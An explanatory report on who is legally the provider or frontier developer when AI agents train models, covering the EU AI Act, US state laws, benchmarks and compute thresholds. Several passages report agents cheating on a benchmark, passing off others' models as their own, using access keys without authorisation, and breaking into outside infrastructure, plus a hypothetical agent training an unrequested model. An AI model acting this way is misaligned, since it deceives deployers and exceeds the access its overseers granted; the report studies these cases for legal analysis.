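# Who is the provider when an AI agent trains a new model

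## What does it mean for an AI agent to train a model, and does it happen?

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of an AI model is the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The provider must document the model and, if the model is among the most capable, notify the authorities and manage its risks. US state laws such as California's SB 53 put comparable duties on a "frontier developer", roughly a person who has trained a very large model. Both definitions most easily fit a company that has its engineers train a model and then offers it to customers.

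AI agents now do part of what those engineers did. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a code terminal or a cloud account. Agents can adapt existing models to new tasks, distil large models into small ones and help AI companies build their next generation of models. A successor model is one whose training was designed, run or substantially carried out by an earlier model acting as an agent. Whether a successor has a provider, and who that is, depends first on who chose the goal and whose accounts the agent used. Those facts vary from one step of the work to the next.

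### How a model comes about

A language model is a large file of numbers, its weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training means changing the numbers. Write p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) for the probability that the model gives to the word fragment that actually came next in some text. Training lowers the sum

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

by nudging every weight slightly in the direction that makes L smaller, then doing the same with the next batch of text. Pre-training starts from random weights and runs through trillions of word fragments. It yields a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

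Everything after that is called post-training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way, but on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. A variant that needs less computing power leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small add-on file. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best where a program can check the answer, which is why it has improved models so much at mathematics and coding.

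A model can also write the training examples, which are then called synthetic data. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student often starts from a base model made by a different company from the teacher's, so the finished model can combine one firm's weights with behaviour learned from another firm's model. Merging combines two models of the same design without any training, by averaging their corresponding weights: θ = αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂, where α sets the mix. An ordinary computer can often do this in minutes, and the result is a model that neither of the original makers released.

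Some of these methods are much harder for an agent than others. Merging takes one command and fine-tuning a small open model takes one rented processor, while pre-training a frontier model takes a data centre running for weeks or months.

### From the goal to the release

Suppose an insurer wants a small model that sorts incoming claims letters, and an employee gives the job to a coding agent. The employee set the goal. An agent can break it into parts or suggest a better one, but agents are still weakest at choosing what is worth doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers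 work with agents. It reports that every category of research work grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

The agent also needs compute. Any current agent can write the few lines of code it takes to rent a processor, but the cloud company requires an account holder and a means of payment, and somebody at the insurer supplied both. Once the agent has the credentials, it can rent more machines without asking anyone again, unless the account has a spending limit. A person did consent to the spending, but that consent may be old and general, and the person may never have heard of the project.

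Agents are well suited to preparing training data, since most of the work is finding data, cleaning it and writing synthetic examples. Permission matters more than skill, because datasets come with licences and commercial teacher models require an access key, whose holder has agreed to terms of use.

Automation has gone furthest in the training code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Anthropic also tests every model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about fifty-two-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

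Launching a training run takes one command, and the work is in monitoring it. Agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), according to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Agents can also fix the problems they find. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude isolated the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days.

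A training run produces many saved versions of the model, and somebody or something has to pick one. If the aim is a high score, the agent can pick the version that scored highest. Usually the score is only a proxy for the aim, and a person has to judge whether the version of the letter-sorter that did best on the test set will also do best on new mail.

Release is technically the easiest step, requiring only an upload to a public library of models or a switch in the insurer's own software. The large companies still keep a person involved at this step. OpenAI says its people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) includes an example from Anthropic in which Claude worked out why a pipeline had broken, repaired it and tested the repair, but left the decision on deployment to an engineer. Policy and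 access rights keep this decision with people, since an agent with publishing rights could release a model about as easily as it saves a file.

Agents' judgement limits how well they choose goals and weigh results, and this limit changes with each new generation of models. Agents also have trouble getting compute and releasing models because they lack accounts, money or permission of their own, and a better model changes little about that.

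### Three situations

Whose accounts and permissions the agent uses depends on where it works.

Employees of an AI company may set an agent to work on the company's next model, using the company's own cluster and weights. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, uses "internal deployment" to mean that a provider develops a model or system and makes it available for use within its own organisation, sometimes for a few months before release and sometimes permanently. He singles out the use of such models to design, train or improve future ones as an important and potentially concerning case. There is little doubt about which organisation is involved, but it is unclear whether the law applies to a model that has not been released outside the company.

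The insurer's project is an example of a customer's agent working on another firm's model. At least four parties are involved: the company that made the agent, the company that made the base model, the cloud company that rents out the processor, and the insurer, which is the deployer (whoever sets an agent to work). None of them has done everything that people ordinarily mean by developing a model. The insurer chose the goal and paid for the work, but it may have no staff who understand fine-tuning.

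An agent may also have no identifiable deployer. It might be a copy running on a stolen cloud account, or it might have kept working after the firm that started it dissolved. Or a person might have started it through so many intermediaries that no authority can find out who it was. If such an agent fine-tunes a model and uploads it, others can download the model, but anyone looking for a responsible company will find only an account name.

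### How far agents get today

People often conflate different degrees of AI involvement when they talk about AI "building itself". With assistance, a person does a step with a model's help, as when an engineer accepts a suggested line of code. With delegation, a person hands an agent one or more consecutive steps and decides what happens after it finishes. With full autonomy, an agent would choose the goal and carry the project through to release without a person making any decisions. Nearly all the published evidence concerns delegation.

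In an early and often-cited case, the AI's role was closer to assistance. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and an automatic test selects the better versions. It found a faster way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used to train Gemini. Google reported that this made that piece of code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini did improve the process that produces its successors, but Google's engineers ran that process, so Google was clearly the one training Gemini.

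*PostTrainBench* (2026), published in March, tests agents on the kind of work the customer's agent does. It gives an agent a base model, a target test and ten hours on a single H100, a data-centre processor from Nvidia. The agent has to find or write its data, choose a training method, run it, look at the scores and try again. The benchmark has 28 combinations of four small base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and seven target tests, which cover school and competition mathematics, coding, the use of software tools, graduate-level science, open-ended chat and medical questions. The best agent reached an overall score of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions of those models that their own makers had tuned for use as assistants.

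An agent could do better than the professionals on a narrow target. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on the tool-use test, higher than Google's own tuned version. This matters for customers like the insurer, who want one task done well and don't need a general assistant.

The March scores are surely out of date. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, runs the same protocol with agents several versions newer, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and compares them with systems built specifically for this job. One of those, AutoTrainess, gives the agent fixed workflows for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging. Another, ANDES, treats writing synthetic data as a skill that can be plugged into an agent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates large numbers of post-training tasks, records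 how agents work through them, and uses the records to train the skill into a model's own weights, producing a model that specialises in training models.

These training runs use very little computation by the standards of AI law. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual for training, so it can perform at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ in ten hours. The EU treats 10²³ operations, some 2,800 times more, as one sign of a general-purpose model, though it is a separate question whether the computation used to train the base model also counts. PostTrainBench shows that agents can carry a small post-training project from data to finished weights. It does not test whether they could run a frontier project, and the benchmark's designers supplied the goal and the processor.

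Some agents in *PostTrainBench* cheated by training on the test questions. Others downloaded a model that its makers had already tuned and submitted it as their own work. The deployer of such a model would believe in good faith that the agent had trained it from the base model, and so would give a wrong answer to anyone who asked where it came from. Some agents also found access keys and used them without authorisation to generate synthetic training data. The owner of those keys became an unwitting participant in the training, because their account supplied the data.

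The numbers from inside AI companies are larger and harder to interpret. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, though people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. By October, according to The Rundown AI, agents were completing 46% of delegated tasks of two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over those months. Agents also seem to be contributing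 more of the ideas. When OpenAI sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, staff credited them to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude graded the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1%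 in February, meaning that it completed most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. Having a company's model grade its own contribution is a weak method, so the exact figure may not be reliable, but the absence of fully autonomous work agrees with what OpenAI reports about who sets priorities and who decides on release.

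The closest thing to an agent-run training project is a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. It addressed a problem from AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The researchers delegated nearly everything between the goal and the result, and a good deal of model development will probably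 be done this way before long.

METR's measurements help explain why the goal and the rubric mattered so much. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's earlier tests, that length doubled roughly every four months, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, which Anthropic notes was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds some capabilities still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reports. The models do worse where success depends on judgement. They produced the failed evaluation designs and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

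How much this has sped up AI development is disputed. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In the public part, as summarised by The Rundown AI, METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of benchmark improvement on clearly defined tasks is 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thinks AI assistance likely explains most of the gain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that, on a naive extrapolation, AI systems are less than a year from fully building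 their own successors.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that such forecasts rest on benchmarks and that real research is messier. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length extrapolated from METR's tests for the same models. The predicted lengths are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam may well be right about the forecasts, but agents would still be doing hours of model development at a stretch, which is enough to raise the question of who the provider is. The speed of progress matters less to that question than how often people intervene, because an agent that fails half its longer tasks needs someone to check its work, and that person's employer could be the provider.

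There is no comparable measurement for agents with no identifiable deployer, and the existing evidence covers only separate parts of what such an agent would need to train a model. Ten hours on one processor is enough for a modest post-training job. In tests, agents have found and used other people's access keys. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it uses to train its models after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In each of these cases, a known organisation had deployed the agents and could stop them.

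## Who can be a provider in law, and can an AI agent be one?

It can be unclear who a model's provider is, even when we know whose agents trained it. The answer depends on the wording of four recent laws, two of which are not yet in effect.

### The laws and where they stand

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises those models, began enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a week earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It delayed key duties for high-risk systems but did not change the definitions of provider and deployer,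 as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the definitions. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that disagrees will probably have to argue its case in court.

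Three US states have laws on frontier models, which all three define as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, a replacement text that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm adds that the California and New York laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration's campaign against state AI regulation. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). That law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives large developers until 2028 to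 publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor.

| Role | Who can hold it | What that person does | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (EU) | "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" | Develops the model or has it developed | Places it on the market under its own name or trademark |
| Deployer (EU) | The same list | Uses an AI system under its authority | The use is not personal and non-professional |
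| Frontier developer (California) | A "person", with no definition in the law's list of terms | "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model | Has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold |
| Frontier developer (New York) | An individual, a company, another nongovernmental organisation or a "group of persons acting in concert" | The same as in California | The same as in California |
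| Frontier developer (Illinois) | Nearly the same list as in New York | "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model | Uses enough computing power to pass the threshold |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same phrase as California's law, including the word "initiated", so in all three states a person can become a frontier developer before the training is finished. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the New York law includes the phrase, but Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) omits "initiated" and describes a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model.

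The laws differ more in who can hold the role than in the verbs they use to define it. A government ministry that trains a model and offers it commercially could be a provider in the EU, because the EU's list includes public authorities. New York and Illinois cover only individuals and nongovernmental organisations.

### Why an agent is neither a person nor a body

In the EU definition, "agency" means a public agency, not an AI agent. A natural person is a human being. A legal person is an entity, such as a company or a foundation, to which a legal system gives rights and duties of its own. No legal system in the EU currently does this for software, so an AI agent could be a provider only if it counted as an "other body".

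Those words must cover something that "natural or legal person" does not. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, lists other roles, such as importer and authorised representative, that are open only to natural or legal persons. The guidelines suggest that the wider list is meant to include groups such as consortia. If a consortium has a model developed for it by various individuals or organisations, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but the consortium itself may be the provider instead. Many research collectives have no legal personality, so it makes sense for "other body" to include them, but they do have members who can receive a letter from the AI Office. A court would need support elsewhere in the Act to extend the phrase to a program with no members, and there is little.

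Under the Act, an AI agent is something a provider supplies, not a provider itself. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an agent satisfies every element of this definition. On its reading, the words about autonomy cover everything from an agent that asks for confirmation at each step to one that never asks, so a more autonomous agent is still a system that a provider supplies. The European Commission likewise says, in its answers to common questions about the Act, that agents are not a separate category and that the existing rules for systems and models apply to them. However, it described its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

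The state laws make the same distinction. Each lists a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the catastrophic risks that developers must manage. That phrase makes sense only if the model and the developer are different things. This helps somewhat in interpreting the California law, because the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) does not include "person" in its list of defined terms. In New York and Illinois, a team of agents would not qualify as a "group of persons acting in concert" unless each agent were already a person.

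An agent also could not carry out the duties. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate before it releases a model, and any provider must be able to pay a fine. A frontier developer must publish a way for a natural person to contact it. An agent could draft the mandate and answer emails, but it has no money of its own, and nobody could enforce a judgment against it.

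### Who does fit

The EU definition handles delegated work well because a provider either develops a model or *has it developed*, and the Act doesn't limit who or what does the developing. In one of the guidelines' examples, actor B develops a model on behalf of actor A, A places it on the market, and A is the provider. The result is the same if B is an agent. If the insurer from the earlier example has its agent train a general-purpose model and then sells access to the model, the insurer is the provider, whether it is regarded as having developed the model with a tool or as having had it developed.

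This assumes that the agent has made a new model. Often it will only have adjusted an existing one, and the Commission's indicative test for such changes compares the computation used for the change with that used for the original model. A model that sorts claims letters is also probably too narrow to be a general-purpose model. The insurer may still be a provider, because the definition also covers AI systems, and for a system it is enough to put it into service, which includes supplying it for one's own use. The insurer would then be the deployer of the coding agent and the provider of the small AI system that the agent built. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent's provider and the provider of the model inside it may be different companies with different duties. The insurer would be a third provider, responsible for the sorting system.

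The phrase "under its own name or trademark" is harder to apply. In one of the guidelines' examples, a company uploads its model to a repository hosted by somebody else, and the company is the provider, not the host. That example applies directly when an agent uploads a model through the insurer's account, because the name on the page is the insurer's. But if the agent opens a new account under an invented name, nobody has released the model under their own name, so the definition, read literally, leaves the model without a provider. The Commission would probably not accept that, since all four of its examples depend on who developed the model, or had it developed, and who released it, rather than on the name. A court has good reason to follow the Commission, because otherwise any company could avoid the Act by releasing its models anonymously.

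A company can become the provider of a model that it had no part in making. Suppose a software firm outside the EU has an agent build a claims system, and the agent picks a base model whose maker has clearly ruled out any use in the EU. If the firm then sells the system to a European insurer, the guidelines treat the firm as the provider of the base model, with the duties that follow, even if nobody at the firm has read the maker's terms.

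The state laws define a frontier developer by the training alone, regardless of whose name is on the model or whether it is placed on the market. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers. That conclusion does not cover a customer whose agent also does some training, but at the insurer's scale such a customer could become a frontier developer only if the computation used to train the base model counted as its own.

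### Can software act "on behalf of" a company?

It matters whether an AI agent can act on anyone's behalf, because two passages in the guidelines depend on this. Under the first, any development of a model after its large pre-training run, by the provider or on the provider's behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle. Under the second, someone who changes a model and is neither its original provider nor acting on that provider's behalf is a downstream modifier, who may become a provider in their own right.

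Under the ordinary law of agency, an AI agent cannot legally act on someone's behalf, because agency is a relationship between two persons, one of whom agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of US case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, when a company's AI agent fine-tunes a model, the company itself is fine-tuning it.

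Whether an AI agent is legally a tool or a representative matters only when it does something that nobody requested. An employer can sometimes disown what a human representative does beyond their authority. An agent with no legal status is a tool and has no authority to exceed, so the company can't disown its actions on that ground. Companies therefore bear more responsibility for their agents than they would if the agents were legal representatives.

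The guidelines also address cases where it is unclear whether the original provider or a downstream company has modified a model. The Commission considers that control of the weights may be an important factor in such cases, and gives the example of fine-tuning through an API, the online interface that a model's maker offers to customers. If the insurer's agent orders fine-tuning that way, the weights never leave the maker's servers, so the maker may count as the one who modified the model, even though the agent chose the data and started the job. Under the state laws, which emphasize who initiated the training, the same facts could point to the insurer.

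### A training run that nobody requested

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to find out why a model does badly on tax questions. The agent finds gaps in the model's knowledge. Instead of reporting them, it copies the weights, fine-tunes the copy on tax documents overnight and leaves the result on the company's cluster. Has the company "initiated" the training of a new model?

The question is unlikely to arise for the largest training runs, because someone would notice them. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 H100 processors almost four months at their theoretical maximum speed. But the state laws count the operations in the original training run together with those in the developer's later fine-tuning, so a few hours' work on a copy of a frontier model may produce another frontier model. The company in the example is already a frontier developer because of the models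 it trained on purpose, but it is unclear whether the tax model is one of its frontier models, for which it must assess risks and report incidents. A company that has never trained a frontier model has more at stake, since the run alone might make it a frontier developer.

The incident rules mostly would not cover such a run. Under all three state laws, loss of control of a frontier model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls is reportable without any injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that openly trains an unwanted model meets neither condition.

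The simplest answer is that the agent is a tool and the company is responsible for what it does with its tools. The company chose the agent, gave it access to the cluster and will benefit if the tax model is good. Courts and legislatures have shown little willingness to hold the AI system responsible instead. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024. Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

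These precedents concern compensation, which a company can pay even for something it knew nothing about, whereas it cannot publish a report on a model it does not know exists. This is a fair reason not to penalise the company for the first night, but a weak reason to deny that the tax model is the company's, because the law can attribute the model to the company at once and start the deadlines when the company finds out. New York already does something similar with safety incidents, where the 72 hours run from when the developer knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred.

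The opposing view is that a machine's actions can't be attributed to anyone if nobody intended or foresaw them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known version of this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that if a machine learns from experience, and its makers and operators cannot in principle predict its behaviour, it is unfair to hold them responsible for it. A company's lawyer could find some support for this view in the statutes. To "initiate" something usually means to start it deliberately. California and New York also cover a person who "intends to use" enough computing power, and nobody at the company intended to use any. New York's law also allows a large developer to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm, and "factor" is broad enough to include an agent's unexpected behaviour.

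These arguments do not help the company much. The New York provision concerns responsibility for harm and does not change the definition of a developer. "Intends to use" is an alternative to "has used", so intention no longer matters once the computation is done. The Illinois provision does not mention intention. "Has trained" has no mental element on its face, so a company whose processors, weights and software have produced a trained model has trained one in the ordinary sense of the words.

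A company would also struggle to argue that such a run was unforeseeable. It need only foresee the kind of thing that happens, and agents have already used access keys without permission. The state laws require large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, so legislators have already anticipated this risk. In the EU, the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes a system's interaction "with other systems, including other AI systems". Nannini and colleagues say the basic compliance task for an agent's provider is to list all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. A company that had done this would know that its agent could start a training job.

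In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues dismissed a system that changes its goals without outside control as "the domain of science fiction". 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that, three months later, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own initiative. This does not prove Nannini and colleagues wrong, since an agent can use forbidden means to pursue the goal it was given. But an agent that breaks into another company's servers might also start a training run without permission, whatever its goal.

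The response to that incident is the best available evidence of how regulators will treat unrequested acts. In September, a Commission spokesman told reporters that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, describes requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, and a request for information doesn't settle the question, but the Commission evidently regards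 the companies as answerable for what their agents did.

Under the EU definition, it would probably become clear who provides the tax model once the company sells it. The company would then have placed the model on the market, and it could hardly deny having developed a model that came from its own weights on its own cluster. The case is harder if the agent both trains the model and uploads it to a public repository. Placing on the market means supplying a model "in the course of a commercial activity", and an upload that nobody at the company wanted looks more like a leak. If the company discovered the upload and kept it online, that would look like a decision to supply the model.

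The same reasoning helps with the state laws. Whatever one calls the first night's training, a company that finds the tax model and goes on using or improving it has adopted it, much as an employer can ratify an unauthorised contract by accepting the benefits. The doubt about who "initiated" the training then matters only until someone finds out, and good monitoring makes that period short. California has an early chance to remove the doubt. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must assess whether to update the definition of a frontier developer, considering, among other things, whether people can tell before training begins that the definition will cover them. A company cannot tell this if it does not know that its agent is about to start training a model.

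The insurer's position is harder than the AI company's. If its agent trains an extra model without being asked, the insurer might blame the agent's maker, and the maker might blame the insurer's instructions. The definition of a deployer supports the maker's side here, because the insurer uses the agent "under its authority" and can revoke its credentials. The maker still has duties as the agent's provider. If it sold an agent that tends to start training runs unprompted, the insurer has a legitimate complaint about the agent, but that does not make the maker the provider of the extra model.

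### Should agents have legal duties of their own?

Some scholars would deal with the gap by giving AI systems legal standing. Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission did not take up the idea. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against granting personhood to AI.

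If a country made agents legal persons, the AI Act would probably cover them without amendment, because "natural or legal person" would then include them. This is attractive because someone would always hold the duties, even when no human had planned the training. An agent with its own assets could pay a fine or compensate a victim.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main objection in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), which is that people would use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. An AI company could arrange for an agent to train its next model and take on the provider's duties, and any fine from the AI Office would then fall on an agent with no money. Supporters can reply that ordinary companies present the same problem and that the law could require agents to hold capital or insurance. But someone would have to supply the capital, and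 the regulator would have wanted to hold that person responsible in the first place.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, makes a more modest proposal. It argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents without making them persons, and that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law. In the tax example, the agent would have a duty not to train a model without permission, and a well-designed agent would ask the engineer first. This could prevent many unrequested training runs, which no rule about attribution can do by itself. The law would still need a provider, because an agent that ignores its duty cannot pay a penalty, and the authorities would have to pursue the company that built or deployed it.

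Company law already allows something close to an agent with legal personality. Anyone can register a company, give an agent access to its bank account and leave the agent to run the business. If the company trains a model and sells it in the EU, the company is the provider, because it is a legal person and has released the model under its own name. However, there may be no one to respond if the AI Office writes to the company.

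## When does further training produce a new model with a new provider?

Agents mostly work on models that somebody has already trained. The insurer's agent starts from another firm's base model, and an AI company's agents spend much of their time improving its existing models. In the EU, two rules in the European Commission's guidelines determine whether such work leads to a new provider. One rule covers the company that made the original model and the other covers anyone else, so the same training can lead to a new provider under one rule but not under the other.

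The European Commission approved its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* in July 2025 and later adopted them formally, with different paragraph numbers. It intends to review them as technology and the market change, but their official page listed no revised version in May 2026.

### The original provider and everyone else

The European Commission counts the original provider's work on a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so that work never produces a new model, whether it happens before or after release. If an AI company used an agent to fine-tune its own model every night for a year, there would still be one model and one provider.

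The company still has all its duties. It must keep the model's documentation current throughout the lifecycle and, if the model has systemic risk, continue to assess and reduce that risk. If its agents begin a new large pre-training run, the result is a new model, but the company is still the provider.

The Commission's reason is that providers distil, compress and merge their models in overlapping rounds, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a draft from April 2025 proposed a compute threshold for deciding when the original provider had made a new model, similar to the one it proposed for outsiders. The Commission dropped the threshold for original providers in July.

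A different rule applies to downstream modifiers. They become the provider of the modified model only if their change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change, according to the Commission, is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

A modifier that passes that threshold has narrower duties than the original provider. It only has to document the modification, not the whole model, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content only have to cover the data it added. Systemic risk is the exception in practice, because if the original model has it, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

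Companies that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but a third party that significantly changes such a model after 2 August 2025 apparently gets no such grace period for its change, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025).

### A worked example

For ordinary large language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

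C ≈ 6PD

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments, or tokens, in the training data. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 400 billion weights and 12.5 trillion training tokens therefore took

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.25 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Now suppose a customer's agent downloads the model and fine-tunes all its weights on 100 billion tokens, which is a lot for a fine-tuning job:

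6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹¹ = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The further training uses 0.8% of the compute used to train the original model, so the customer does not become a provider. A thousand H100 processors running at their theoretical maximum speed would finish it in under three days. To reach a third of the original compute, the agent would have to train on about 4.2 trillion tokens, which would take the same processors almost four months.

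P is the same in both sums and cancels out, so for further training of this kind the one-third test compares only amounts of data. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat models equally whatever their number of weights. The threshold does that, but it treats models differently if their makers used different amounts of data. The Commission's sample models include one with 600 million weights and 36 trillion training tokens, and one with 2.5 billion weights and 12 trillion tokens. A modifier could add 12 trillion tokens to the first before reaching a third, but only 4 trillion to the second, although the second has about four times as many weights.

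Under the April draft, the customer in the example would instead have counted as a provider. According to the Future of Life Institute, the draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for modifiers of general-purpose models, and the agent's fine-tuning would have used more than seventy times that amount.

Few modifiers today use close to a third of the original model's training compute, as the Commission acknowledges, and it calls the criterion primarily forward-looking. Reinforcement learning may bring modifiers closer to the threshold. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, cite an estimate that post-training may have accounted for 40% of the compute used for OpenAI's o1. That would be two-thirds of the compute used before post-training, so anyone who did the same amount of post-training on another company's base model would easily pass the threshold.

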